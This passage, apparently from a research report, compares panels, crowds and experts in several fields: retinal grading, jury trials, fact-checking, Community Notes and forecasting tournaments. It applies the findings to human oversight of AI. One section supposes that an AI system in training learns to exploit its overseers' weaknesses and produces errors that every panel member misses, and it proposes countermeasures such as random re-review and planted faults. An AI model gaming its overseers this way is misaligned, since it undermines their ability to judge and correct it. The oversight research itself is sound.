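Discussion did not help panels of three copies of the same model in either of the two tasks where the researchers tried it. This is consistent with Carro's experiment, where forced agreement did harm and every panel that had to agree consisted of copies of the same model. Those panels also had to choose between two answers, whereas the panels of different models could agree on any point on a scale.

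In three of the four tasks, however, the best model alone was more accurate than the group that talked. Google's model was the best at counting disks and forecasting football but the worst at judging papers and spotting sabotage. A developer who knows which judge is best for a task may do better to use that judge alone, so a diverse panel is most useful when nobody knows which judge that is.

### Panels that check AI output

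Jain and colleagues had several crowdworkers independently check each of 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models. Individuals were right 75.1 per cent of the time, and the majority of five or six people was right 80.6 per cent. Five judges with the same individual accuracy would have reached about 90 per cent if their errors had been independent. Voting achieved less than half of that gain, presumably because the same sentences misled many of the workers. An AI fact-checker working alone scored 87.7 per cent.

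The human panels were still useful where the AI was unsure. On the 280 sentences it was least confident about, the AI was right 60.5 per cent of the time and the human majority 71.3 per cent. Sending only those sentences to people raised overall accuracy to 89.3 per cent. In a later round, workers could also see the web passages the AI had found, but not its reasoning or verdict. Their majority was then right on 84.5 per cent of the difficult sentences, which raised the combined system's accuracy to 91.3 per cent.

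Giving each panel member an equal vote works poorly if only a few of them can do the task. In the pilot for *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (2025), five people tried to tell AI-written text from human writing, and only one, who edited AI text every day, was highly accurate. The other four could have outvoted that person. The researchers then recruited people with similar experience, tested them and formed a panel of five who had passed.

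Experience also made a difference to fact-checking. When Jain and colleagues returned to their pool of workers for a third round, individuals working without AI help were right 82.7 per cent of the time, more often than the majority of five or six beginners had been in the first round. The workers had slowed from 25 sentences an hour to an average of 13 across the third round's experiments, but one experienced worker still needed less than five minutes per sentence, while the beginners had needed about 13 minutes between them. Practice may not explain all of the improvement, because weaker workers may have dropped out between rounds.

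## Trained adjudicators in medicine, the courts and fact-checking

Eye specialists, court judges and fact-checkers spend years judging cases on which competent people disagree. In each field, researchers have compared several kinds of adjudicator on the same cases.

### Voting and discussion among eye specialists

Diabetes can damage the blood vessels of the retina. Doctors grade this damage from photographs of the back of the eye, using a five-step scale: none, mild, moderate, severe or proliferative. In *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards for evaluating machine learning* (Krause, Gulshan and colleagues, 2017), three retina specialists independently graded 1,813 photographs. They then discussed every photograph they had disagreed on until all three agreed on a grade. The researchers treated these final grades as the right answers. Three general ophthalmologists,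 who took no part in the discussions, graded the same photographs.

| Percentage of moderate or worse cases found | Retina specialists | General ophthalmologists |
|---|---|---|
| Each grader alone | 74.4, 74.6 and 82.1 | 74.9, 75.2 and 76.4 |
| Majority of three | 88.1 | 83.8 |
| After discussion | 100, by definition | – |

False alarms were rare for everyone. Two of the three specialists found no more disease than the ophthalmologists did, even though the specialists' own panel had set the right answers. Adding two colleagues helped an ophthalmologist more than a specialist's extra training would have.

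With only six graders, this is weak evidence that specialist training adds little, and training may make graders more consistent even if it doesn't make them more accurate. *Examining the Role of Telemedicine in Diabetic Retinopathy* describes a small study by Liu and colleagues in which a retina specialist agreed with their own earlier readings 90 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent for an optometrist and a general ophthalmologist.

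The photographs included 210 moderate or worse cases, and the specialists missed 25 of them when they voted. In 22 of the 25, two specialists had seen no disease and the third had seen some. A vote discards what the third specialist saw, but in a discussion that person can point to the spot and ask the others to look again. Discussion also removed ten false alarms.

A retina specialist reviewed the 193 photographs on which the ophthalmologists' vote differed from the specialists' final grade. In 36 per cent, the ophthalmologists had missed a microaneurysm (a tiny bulge in a blood vessel) or disagreed with the specialists about whether one was there. Another 20 per cent involved artefacts such as dust on the lens, which can look like disease. Dust marks recur across photographs, so a grader who misreads one will repeat the mistake.

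Some disagreements came from unclear official definitions, such as how many haemorrhages make a case severe, rather than from mistakes. The specialists settled these by agreeing on more precise definitions. They said afterwards that they had worked to a finer standard than doctors use in everyday practice.

The "100 per cent" in the table should be read with caution, because the panel discussed only the photographs on which its members had disagreed. If all three specialists missed a case, the answer key recorded a healthy eye. Given how often each specialist found disease when working alone, three people with independent errors would have found about 87 per cent of cases by majority vote, almost exactly what the panel achieved. But the specialists' errors may be less independent than this suggests, because the data could not include errors that all three shared, which would have been the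 clearest evidence of correlation.

Different panels do at least reach similar answers. Ali, Basham and colleagues (2019), in *Remote Tool-based Adjudication for Grading Diabetic Retinopathy*, gave the same 499 photographs to five panels of three specialists. One panel met in person, and the members of the other four worked online at different times. The online panels' grades agreed closely with the in-person panel's (weighted kappas of 0.92 to 0.96, which give partial credit for near misses). One forceful member is therefore unlikely to have decided the results, although specialists with similar training could still share a blind spot.

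The best way to combine experts' opinions can depend on what they are judging. In *Improving reference standards for validation of AI-based radiography*, Duggan, Reicher and Shetty (2021) had two panels of three radiologists look for six kinds of abnormality in 1,100 chest X-rays, and measured which way of combining opinions gave the most reproducible answers. Discussion worked best for some abnormalities, a majority vote for others, and a rule that favours sensitivity over caution for others still.

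### What discussion costs

Discussion takes a lot of specialists' time. *Expert Discussions Improve Comprehension of Difficult Cases in Medical Image Assessment* (Schaekermann, Cai and colleagues, 2020) describes a panel that disagreed about 170 of 499 retinal photographs. The specialists took turns reviewing each one, explaining their reasoning in writing, until they agreed or had reviewed it fifteen times in total.

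To keep costs down, Krause and colleagues trained an AI system on about 1.67 million photographs with cheaper labels, then used 3,737 photographs that specialists had discussed to choose the system's settings. The system was about as accurate as individual specialists.

Better labels also made progress easier to measure. Krause and colleagues scored their systems by AUC, the chance that a system ranks a randomly chosen diseased eye above a healthy one. Against the specialists' votes, an older system scored 0.952 and the new one 0.986. Against the grades reached by discussion, the older system scored 0.942 and the new one still scored 0.986. The votes had hidden part of the improvement by making the older system look better than it was. A developer could divide the work in the same way, with crowdworkers labelling training data and an expert panel judging evaluations, as long as the cheap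 labels are mostly right.

How a panel discusses a case can also affect its decision. Schaekermann, Beaton and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Expert Disagreement in Medical Data Analysis through Structured Adjudication*, watched three technicians meet in person to discuss recordings of sleeping patients. The discussion sometimes favoured the most dominant or seemingly most expert member, and jokes about a colleague's grading style distracted from the case. The researchers therefore built an online tool that hid the experts' identities and backgrounds. Duggan's radiologists did not know who their colleagues were either.

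Written discussions can also be used to teach. In a 2020 study, Schaekermann and colleagues asked ten less specialised eye-care professionals to grade 36 difficult photographs and told them which ones they had got wrong. Some also read the specialists' written discussions of those cases. Those participants understood the right answers better, but when everyone graded 36 new photographs, they were significantly more accurate than the others on only one of four diseases. With ten participants, the study could have missed a moderate benefit.

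### Judges and juries on the same trials

In a criminal jury trial, a trained adjudicator and a panel of laypeople hear the same case. For *The American Jury* (1966), the first large study of juries, Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel asked 555 American judges how they would have decided 3,576 trials that juries had decided in the 1950s. *Judge-Jury Agreement in Criminal Cases* (Eisenberg, Hannaford-Agor and colleagues, 2005) repeated the comparison with 318 trials from four places in 2000 and 2001. In the later study, judges recorded their own verdicts before they heard the jury's.

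| Percentage of trials | 1950s | 2000–2001 |
|---|---|---|
| Both would convict | 64 | 62 |
| Both would acquit | 14 | 13 |
| Only the judge would convict | 19 | 19 |
| Only the jury would convict | 3 | 6 |
| Total agreement | 78 | 75 |

These figures count half of the hung juries as convictions and half as acquittals. The judges gave hypothetical verdicts, and might have been more cautious if their decisions, like the juries', could have sent people to prison.

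Eisenberg and colleagues found little sign that juries disagreed with judges more often in complicated cases, as would be expected if juries disagreed because they could not follow the trial. Juries seemed to need stronger evidence than judges before they would convict. When judges rated the evidence for conviction 4 on a scale from 1 to 7, they would have convicted about 65 per cent of the time, while juries convicted about half the time. The pattern was similar when the researchers used the jurors' ratings.

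How much evidence to require is partly a question of values, because a stricter standard acquits more innocent people but also more guilty ones. *Liberation Reconsidered* (Farrell and Givelber, 2010) recalls Kalven and Zeisel's related suggestion that close cases "liberate" jurors to act on values outside the law. A developer comparing crowdworkers with experts could mistake a difference in caution for a difference in competence. For example, our pharmacist and a programmer might agree about every fault in the program but disagree about whether to install it.

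### Why agreement is not accuracy

Judges and juries would often agree even if both ignored the evidence, because both usually convict. Spencer (2006), in *Estimating the Accuracy of Jury Verdicts*, calculates that they would agree by chance in 62 per cent of the trials. In the later study they actually agreed in 77 per cent, excluding hung juries, which gives a kappa of only 0.38.

Agreement can nevertheless put a rough limit on accuracy. Suppose the judge and the jury are each right with probability p and err independently. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their rate of agreement is

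a = p² + (1 − p)².

Solving this for p gives

p = (1 + √(2a − 1)) / 2.

If two adjudicators agree 77% of the time (a = 0.77), the equation gives p ≈ 0.87, meaning each is right about 87% of the time. It also gives p ≈ 0.13, because two adjudicators who are each wrong about 87% of the time would agree equally often. Ruling out the second solution requires information other than the agreement rate.

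Judge and jury hear the same witnesses, so they probably make some of the same mistakes. With an error correlation of ρ, the rate of agreement becomes

a = 1 − 2p(1 − p)(1 − ρ).

If ρ is 0.3, 77 per cent agreement implies only 79 per cent accuracy. Spencer therefore treats 87 per cent as a probable overestimate of how often these juries were right. He also assumes that judges are, on average, at least as accurate as juries.

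Spencer then used the ratings of the evidence to model the two kinds of error separately. He estimated that juries convicted about 25 per cent of the defendants who were not guilty and acquitted about 14 per cent of those who were guilty. Judges were 2 to 5 percentage points more accurate overall, a difference well within the margin of error, but they would have convicted more of the innocent. By the best available estimate, then, one trained professional is about as accurate as a panel of laypeople who have discussed the case. That estimate depends heavily on the model, and it can't separate the effect of legal training from the effect of having twelve people instead of one.

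### Whether judges escape common biases

Legal training seems to teach judges to tell one standard of proof from another. Eisenberg and colleagues cite a 1971 study in which Simon and Mahan asked 106 judges and 25 jurors to express the standards as probabilities. Judges wanted 89 per cent certainty for a criminal conviction and 61 per cent for a civil verdict. Jurors gave 79 and 77 per cent, which hardly distinguishes the two. If people acted on these figures, juries would convict more readily than judges, but in real trials they convict less readily. Adjudicators' stated standards are evidently a poor guide to how they decide.

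Training protects judges less well against irrelevant influences. In *Inside the Judicial Mind* (2001), Guthrie, Rachlinski and Wistrich tested 167 American federal magistrate judges for five common biases and found all five, although two were somewhat weaker than in laypeople. In one test, a badly injured man was suing a company. Some judges first had to rule on a meritless request to dismiss the case because it was worth less than $75,000, the minimum for a federal court. They awarded an average of $882,000, while judges who had not seen the request awarded $1,249,000. The $75,000 figure lowered the awards even though it had nothing to do with the man's injuries. An AI system that starts by confidently stating a number could influence an experienced overseer in the same way.

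It is harder to tell whether such biases make judges' ordinary decisions wrong. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, point out that an opinion's legal correctness is very difficult to measure. They instead review research on bail, sentencing and parole, where later arrests and missed court dates show whether a prediction was right. Judges can notice things that a statistical tool has no record of, such as remorse, but fatigue and a defendant's manner may also sway them. Studies comparing judges' predictions with those of such tools have had mixed results.

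Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that judges often override these tools' recommendations, which have had modest effects at most on decisions. Recchia's freelancers, by contrast, mostly went along with GPT-4. Judges' professional confidence may explain the difference, but so may the tools' unreliability. In one review of tools for pretrial decisions, AUC ranged from 0.64 to 0.73, where 0.5 is guessing. There is little evidence about when overriding the tools improves a decision, so judges' willingness to do it does not yet show good judgement.

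### How many laypeople match a fact-checker

Professional fact-checkers have to judge whether claims are true, often quickly and on subjects they do not know. *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds* (Allen, Arechar and colleagues, 2021) compared three of them with 1,128 Americans recruited through Mechanical Turk. Both groups judged news articles from a set of 207 that Facebook's software had picked out, many because they seemed likely to mislead. The fact-checkers researched each article online. The laypeople did no research and took about 36 seconds per article. They saw only the headline and opening sentences, though half of them were also shown the publisher's name.

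The three professionals put an article in the same category (true, misleading, false or can't tell) only 49 per cent of the time, and in 9 per cent of cases they each chose a different one. Their numerical ratings of accuracy had an average correlation of 0.62 overall and 0.56 for political articles. When the researchers discussed an early batch with them, the disagreements turned out to be reasoned rather than careless.

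Allen and colleagues then averaged the ratings of laypeople in groups with equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans. With eight people who knew the publisher, or twelve who did not, the group's average rating correlated with the fact-checkers' average about as well as the fact-checkers' ratings correlated with one another. With 22 people who knew the publisher, the correlation was 0.66, significantly higher than the 0.62 among the fact-checkers.

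This comparison flatters the crowd, because an average of three ratings contains less noise than one rating and is easier to agree with. If three fact-checkers correlate at 0.62 with one another, we would expect a fourth like them to correlate with their average at

0.62 / √((1 + 2 × 0.62) / 3) ≈ 0.72.

By that standard, 22 laypeople fall slightly short of one more professional. They are still good value, since ten of them cost about 90 cents per article, whereas a fact-checker might spend up to half an hour on it.

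The crowd was less accurate on articles that the fact-checkers disagreed about, which is where help was most needed. A group of 26 people who knew the publisher sorted true articles from the rest with 83 per cent accuracy when the fact-checkers were unanimous and 74 per cent when they were not. Part of the drop must come from the answer key, which is less reliable when the fact-checkers disagree.

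Choosing better laypeople saved money but did little for accuracy. People who knew more about politics, or who did better on questions that invite a quick wrong answer, agreed more with the fact-checkers. Yet a group of 26 drawn only from the better half did not do significantly better than an ordinary group of 26. Selected groups did reach the professionals' level of agreement with about half as many people, so selection is worth more to a developer who can afford only a few judges per question than to one who can afford dozens.

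### Agreement between people who usually disagree

Allen and colleagues assigned articles at random, which makes it hard for a group of partisans to flood the ratings. They warn that a system in which people choose what to rate could be more vulnerable, and give the example of Twitter's Birdwatch, now called Community Notes on X. Its users write short notes that correct or add context to a post, and other users rate whether each note is helpful.

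To guard against one side simply outvoting the other, the system looks for approval from people who usually disagree. As Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues describe in *Birdwatch* (2022), it models the rating that user u gives to note n as

rating = μ + i(u) + i(n) + f(u) × f(n).

Here μ is the average rating, and i(u) is high for users who approve of most notes. The product f(u) × f(n) is large when the user's viewpoint matches the note's. The system estimates viewpoints from the pattern of past ratings, so users don't have to declare a political party. The last term, i(n), is the approval that remains after the system has accounted for the other terms. X shows a note to everyone only if its i(n) is high enough.

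Suppose 90 users on one side all approve of a note and 10 on the other side reject it. In a simple vote, the note gets 90 per cent approval. The model attributes most of that support to shared viewpoint, so the note scores roughly the same as one that half of each side likes. A note that 70 per cent of each side approves of would lose to it in a simple vote but score higher under the model.

Bridging political camps addresses errors that users share because of their politics. Users on both sides can still believe the same falsehood, and the model then treats their agreement as a sign of quality. People would probably not divide by politics over an AI system's mistake about an unfamiliar protein, so bridging would offer little protection against it. A developer would have to find out which differences between judges, perhaps in training or method, lead them to make different mistakes.

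### What carries over to overseeing AI

An AI system in training may receive thousands of judgments from the same pool of overseers, and so could learn to exploit their weaknesses. Trial lawyers also adapt their arguments to a jury, but they face a new one each time and have only a few days to learn its weaknesses. Retinal photographs do not adapt to their graders at all. Replacing overseers regularly, as courts replace jurors, would make individual quirks harder to exploit, but not the errors that people in general tend to make.

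These professions also differ in how often their members learn of their mistakes. A patient's later scans can show that a doctor missed something, and new reporting can expose a bad fact-check. Courts seldom get such a correction, except in rare cases such as when DNA evidence overturns a verdict. This makes courts the closest parallel to an overseer who may never learn the right answer. They partly compensate through procedure, by letting each side answer the other and by setting rules for evidence and the burden of proof. Such rules can make a verdict fairer and easier to accept, but forty years after Kalven and Zeisel's work, Spencer could still only estimate how often juries are right.

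A developer could adopt several of the medical panels' practices directly, because they need no answer key. Members give their own verdict before they see anyone else's, explain it in writing and discuss disagreements without knowing who wrote what. A structured checklist of features also helped Ali's panels reach agreement in fewer rounds.

The eye specialists saved time by discussing only the cases on which they disagreed. It would be dangerous for a panel overseeing AI to copy this unchanged, because an AI system trained to win approval will tend to produce errors that every member misses. The panel should therefore also re-examine a random sample of the outputs it approved unanimously, with more time and better tools. The developer could add some outputs with planted faults, which would at least show how often the panel misses faults of that kind.

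## Forecasting tournaments: experts, selected amateurs and averaged crowds

Planted faults test a panel only on mistakes that somebody already understands, because whoever plants a fault has to know where it is. Forecasting tournaments let researchers compare experts, selected amateurs and averaged crowds on questions that nobody can answer for certain at the time. For example, the organisers might ask whether a prime minister will leave office before January. They don't know the answer when they ask, but they will by January.

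### Scoring a probability

Forecasters state probabilities, and organisers usually mark them with the *Brier score*. For each possible outcome, they take the gap between the forecast and the result, counting the result as 1 if the outcome happens and 0 if it does not. They square the gaps and add them up. Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014), in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, give the example of someone who thinks an event 90 per cent likely. If it happens, the score is

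(0.9 − 1)² + (0.1 − 0)² = 0.02,

and if it does not, the score is

(0.9 − 0)² + (0.1 − 1)² = 1.62.

Lower is better. Certainty scores 0 when right and 2 when wrong, and answering "50 per cent" always scores 0.5. (The Brier score of Rahman's judges counted only one of the two outcomes, so figures on that scale are half as large.)

Lower scores are better under this rule, and forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. Someone who thinks an event is 70 per cent likely can expect a score of 0.42 if they say 70 per cent, 0.5 if they say 50 per cent and 0.6 if they say 100 per cent.

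### Tetlock's political experts

Harford's *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* (2026) recalls that in the 1980s the psychologist Philip Tetlock noticed that highly credentialed analysts disagreed fundamentally about how the Cold War was going. They could not all be right, and their credentials did not show who was. Tetlock collected forecasts from 284 experts over about two decades and published the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). Specialists were hardly more accurate in their own field than experts from other fields. Good Authority's *Does anyone make accurate geopolitical predictions?*, by scholars who later worked on the same problem, mentions a long-term study, evidently Tetlock's, in which people often struggled to beat simple actuarial models even in their own areas. Such a model might assume only that coups will keep happening about as often as they have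 in the past.

This was a good reason to distrust credentials, but it didn't identify anyone better, because nobody had yet looked for amateurs with a proven record.

### The Good Judgment Project

IARPA, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, paid for a forecasting tournament that began in 2011. Five university-based teams competed to give the most accurate probabilities for world events, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 2012. Tetlock and Barbara Mellers led the Good Judgment Project, which won in both of the first two years. They also ran experiments within their team by randomly assigning forecasters to different conditions.

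The project's forecasters were amateurs only in that forecasting was not their job. All had a degree, almost two thirds had some postgraduate training, and each spent about two hours on psychological and political tests before starting. The project paid them a flat fee regardless of accuracy, but showed them their own Brier scores and a leaderboard. Together they forecast 199 outcomes over two years. Questions stayed open for 102 days on average, and forecasters could revise their forecasts as often as they liked.

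These are the average Brier scores from the second year, for questions that stayed open at least a month.

| Forecasters | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, untrained | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Alone, trained | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| In teams, untrained | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| In teams, trained | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Superforecasters | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

On a question with two outcomes, someone who gives 56 per cent to the outcome that happens scores 0.39, and someone who gives it 69 per cent scores 0.19. The superforecasters were about as accurate in a question's first week as untrained individuals were in its last.

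The training taught people to ask how often similar events had happened before, to average the estimates of polls, models and experts, and to watch for overconfidence and confirmation bias. In the middle weeks it improved the scores of people working alone by about 8 per cent, from 0.39 to 0.36 (lower is better), compared with 10 per cent in the first year. A rival course on imagining different futures helped less. The gains were modest, but they lasted all year, and the training took only about 45 minutes. Recchia's freelancers, who became surer of wrong answers because they had found no evidence against them, might have benefited from the same lesson on confirmation bias.

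Working in a team of up to 15 people lowered untrained forecasters' scores (lower is better) by 18 per cent in the middle weeks. Training and teamwork together lowered scores by 28 per cent. Pharmacy Times' *Teams Better Than Individuals at Intelligence Analysis, Research Finds* puts the teams' advantage at only about 10 per cent, so the size of the advantage depends on how it is measured.

In the first year, another group worked alone but could see the spread of other people's forecasts. They were more accurate than people who couldn't see it and less accurate than people in teams. In the middle weeks, untrained forecasters scored 0.40 alone, 0.39 when they could see others' numbers and 0.33 in teams (lower is better), so most of the teams' advantage came from talking. Team members swapped news articles and explained their reasoning, and those who commented more tended to be more accurate.

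Discussion did not help Carro's participants, but they had all read the same six arguments and talked for ten minutes at most. Members of a forecasting team had months to find things their teammates had missed. The two studies also measure slightly different things. The scores in the table belong to individuals, so they show that a person forecasts better in a team, which could happen if weak members simply copied strong ones. They don't show whether the average forecast of 15 teammates beats the average of 15 people working apart.

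### Selecting the best

After the first year, the project put its 60 best forecasters, about the top 2 per cent, into five teams of their own and called them *superforecasters*. Their second-year score in the middle weeks was 0.19, about a third lower than that of ordinary trained teams.

If the superforecasters' first-year success had been luck, they should have fallen back towards the average. *Identifying and cultivating superforecasters as a method of improving probabilistic predictions* (Mellers and colleagues, 2015) reports that for two years in a row they did not. But besides being selected for their success, they had unusually able teammates and worked much harder, making 7.8 forecasts per question where members of ordinary teams made 1.6. Their better teammates may have hidden some decline. To separate these effects, the project would have had to leave some of its top performers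 in ordinary teams, and it didn't.

For a developer who wants good overseers, the combination of the superforecasters' advantages may matter more than any one of them. Someone hired for a good record who then works alone on hundreds of items a day would have only one of those advantages.

The superforecasters were better calibrated than other people, but much of their advantage lay in *resolution*, the ability to tell events that will happen from those that won't. If a fifth of disputed elections lead to violence, a forecaster who says "20 per cent" every time is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide which embassy to evacuate. Similarly, an overseer who knows that a tenth of an AI agent's programs are faulty, and gives each one a 10 per cent chance of being faulty, doesn't help anyone decide which programs to reject.

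*The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (2015) analyses more than 150,000 forecasts by 743 of the project's participants. The main personal traits of those who did well were cognitive ability, open-mindedness and political knowledge. So knowing the subject helped, among people who already knew more than the general public. Unlike ordinary hiring, the project measured knowledge and accuracy directly and took no account of job titles.

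### Why averages are pushed outwards

The project's most accurate forecasts came from combining many people's probabilities with a formula. According to Mellers and colleagues, the best formula gave more weight to some forecasters and to recent forecasts, then moved the average further from 50 per cent, a step called *extremising*.

It makes up for information lost in averaging. Suppose five people each begin at 50 per cent on whether a government will fall, and each then learns a different fact, such as a resignation or a poll result. Each fact multiplies the odds by 7/3, so each person now says 70 per cent, and the average is also 70 per cent. But someone who knew all five facts would multiply the odds by 7/3 five times, to about 69 to 1, and say 98.6 per cent. If all five people had instead read the same article, 70 per cent would be right.

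Extremising chooses a point between these cases. A common version turns an average p into

pᵃ / (pᵃ + (1 − p)ᵃ).

In this example, a is the number of independent facts the group has between them, so it works much like the effective number of judges. The average stays at 70 per cent when a is 1, rises to 84.5 per cent when a is 2, and reaches 98.6 per cent when a is 5.

Averages are also too moderate near the ends of the scale because forecasters have more room to err towards the middle. If the right figure is 97 per cent, a careless forecaster can be 40 points too low but at most 3 points too high, so careless errors pull the average down.

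Extremising too far makes forecasts worse. If events to which a group gives 70 per cent actually happen 85 per cent of the time, moving the forecast to 84.5 per cent improves the expected Brier score from 0.30 to 0.26. If they happen 70 per cent of the time, the same move worsens it from 0.42 to 0.46. Finding out which case applies requires many past forecasts with known outcomes. A panel of overseers with no such record would have to guess the value of a, and if its members made the same errors, as Dooskin's A/B testers did, extremising would make the panel nearly certain of a wrong answer it was already confident in.

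### Small crowds with a good record

The most accurate forecasters are not always the most useful to a group. In *Identifying Expertise to Extract the Wisdom of Crowds*, Budescu and Chen (2015) measure each judge's *contribution*, or how much the crowd's score improves when that judge is included. They drop everyone who makes the crowd worse and weight the rest by how much they improve it.

If four judges each give an 80 per cent chance to the same four events, and three of the events happen, each judge has a Brier score of 0.38, and so does their average forecast. Adding a fifth judge who made the same forecasts would not change the average's score. A fifth judge who instead gave 50 per cent to the three events that happened and 20 per cent to the one that didn't would have a slightly worse score alone, at 0.395. But adding that judge would improve the average's score to 0.33, because the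 fifth judge gave a low probability to the event that the other four wrongly expected.

Budescu and Chen tested the method on 1,233 people who had forecast almost 200 events. It beat both the plain average and averages that weighted people by their own accuracy. They attribute its success to finding people who consistently do better than the crowd. In *Contribution weighted model*, a set of slides on the same work, Chen reports that using only 15 contributors, chosen using 40 practice questions, reduced costs by 46 per cent. Chen adds that the method works best when the crowd has some expertise, from training or teamwork.

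Khan and colleagues dropped the workers who agreed least with the rest. Budescu and Chen's method could keep such workers if their disagreements tended to be correct. It is the better filter for a panel whose members may share errors, but unlike filtering by agreement, it needs an answer key.

### The contest with intelligence analysts

Superforecasters owe much of their fame to a claim that they were 30 per cent more accurate than professional intelligence analysts who could read secret reports. Leech and Yagudin (2022), in *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts*, traced this claim to its source and found a weaker result.

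Goldstein and colleagues compared the Good Judgment Project with a prediction market inside the US intelligence community. In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, and the price serves as the group's estimate of the event's probability. The analysts traded using whatever classified information they had. The project's best formula was about 35 per cent more accurate than the analysts' market on the same questions.

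But that formula drew on thousands of ordinary forecasters as well as a few dozen superforecasters. A representative of Good Judgment, the company that grew out of the project, later confirmed that the study had no group of only superforecasters. Goldstein and colleagues also picked the formula after comparing the results of about twenty. They replied that several others were within 2 per cent of it, which makes luck a poor explanation for the gap. But the two sides combined their forecasts in different ways. When the project's forecasters used a prediction market, as the analysts had, they did about as well as the analysts, while a simple average of their forecasts did notably worse than the analysts' market.

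The comparison is therefore mostly evidence about methods of combining forecasts. The amateurs were clearly behind the analysts when their forecasts were simply averaged but a third ahead with the best formula, so selecting, weighting and extremising must together have reduced error by more than a third. The figures do not show how much of that reduction came from extremising alone.

The analysts may not have been experts on the questions either. One commenter on the review pointed out that a specialist in the Horn of Africa could have been forecasting the price of the rouble. *Too soon to tell*, a 2019 commentary on research about the same market, describes the traders as self-selected, probably comfortable with numbers, and given clear feedback on their accuracy. They were more like the project's volunteers than like the average analyst writing reports.

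Leech and Yagudin looked for other comparisons and found few good ones. In the best one, forecasters and health professionals did about equally well. In an unpublished extension of another study, the only one to compare a crowd of forecasters with a crowd of experts, the forecasters did about 3 per cent better. Leech and Yagudin were 99 per cent sure that skilled forecasters beat the public and 95 per cent sure that they beat simple models, but they found no solid case that generalists beat experts. They gave experts with basic forecasting training and the will to practise a 33 per cent chance of matching the best generalists.

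Warren Hatch of Good Judgment objected that most of the studies did not include superforecasters, and that the best results come from using them together with experts. His company sells their forecasts, but the objection is fair. Studies without superforecasters cannot show that superforecasters are no better than experts, nor can they support the 30 per cent claim.

### Experts and superforecasters on catastrophe

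The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit, compared the two groups directly in 2022. Its *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* brought together 169 superforecasters and experts for four months. They answered questions about nuclear war, pandemics, climate change and AI, some covering the next few years and others the rest of the century. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes four stages of forecasting and discussion. The rules rewarded participants for accuracy and for explanations that made other people more accurate.

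According to Longterm Wiki, the median expert gave a 3 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, the median superforecaster gave 0.38 per cent, and months of structured debate hardly brought the two groups closer. The Forecasting Research Institute then brought together 22 people who disagreed even more strongly. The concerned participants, all of them experts, put the risk of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20 per cent, while the sceptics, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12 per cent. The two sides worked together to find questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would do most to change their minds.

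A panel of overseers could fail in the same way. The participants were able people with time, information and an incentive to persuade one another, but an average of their answers would have matched almost nobody's view. A median would have depended mainly on how many people the organisers invited from each group.

Some of the tournament's shorter-term questions now have answers, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* (2025) covers 38 of the 172. Superforecasters and experts answering in their own fields were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate of the superforecaster and expert groups differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could be chance. A sample of the educated public did far worse. The median of everyone's forecasts beat the typical individual by about one standard deviation, so averaging helped much more than choosing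 between superforecasters and experts would have.

Individual forecasters in both groups did no better than a rule that nothing would change, or one that current trends would continue. This result conflicts with Leech and Yagudin's confidence that forecasters beat simple models. Part of the reason for it is that many questions concerned rare events or slow-moving quantities, on which such rules do well.

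On AI, both groups were too cautious. The table gives the probability that each assigned to what actually happened.

| Outcome | Experts (%) | Superforecasters (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 21.4 | 9.3 |
| Score reached on MMLU, the exam questions | 25 | 7.2 |
| Score reached on QuALITY, the reading questions | 43.5 | 20.1 |
| Gold-medal performance at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6 | 2.3 |

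If each question is treated as having two outcomes, these forecasts give Brier scores of about 1.17 for the experts and 1.64 for the superforecasters. Answering "50 per cent" each time would have scored 0.5.

The AI experts' better forecasts may not mean that they know something generalists don't. Experts also expected faster progress in climate technology, and there they were less accurate than superforecasters. They thought hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters said $4.50 and the actual price was $7.50. Their forecast for the amount of carbon dioxide that machines would capture from the air was about twice the superforecasters' and sixty times too high. Perhaps people who work on a technology tend to expect more of it, and AI happened to progress fast enough to make the experts' forecasts more accurate. The four AI questions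 are also closely related, so the results are closer to one piece of evidence than to four independent ones.

The Institute hoped to use short-term accuracy to judge whose long-term views to trust, but it found no relation between participants' accuracy and their long-term views. The most accurate quarter of participants held much the same range of views on the dangers of this century as the least accurate.

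### Later forecasts of AI

Since 2025, the Institute has surveyed a regular panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median expert gave a 60 per cent chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem in mathematics by 2040. AI solved one in 2026, though top forecasters had still put the chance of that happening within the year at only 5 per cent that summer (Alexander, 2026, *The AI Forecasting Agenda*).

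The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports forecasts for artificial general intelligence, defined as a commercially available system that outperforms strong professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Experts and superforecasters both gave a median probability of 80 per cent that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming that happens, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

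Superforecasters no longer expect slower AI progress than experts on every question. They expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80 per cent reliability by 2028, while experts expected this by 2030. On a ten-point scale of AI's impact by 2040, where electricity ranks at 8, the superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89 in nine months and the experts' from 7.86 to 8.06, which roughly halved the gap. Events seem to have changed people's forecasts where argument had not, though the impact scale concerns something milder than extinction.

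AI also progressed faster than the panel expected. In April and May, the panel forecast how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80 per cent reliability by the end of 2026. The experts' median answer was 3.4 hours and the superforecasters' was 3.5, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened. Before the survey closed, a new model had reached 3.1 hours.

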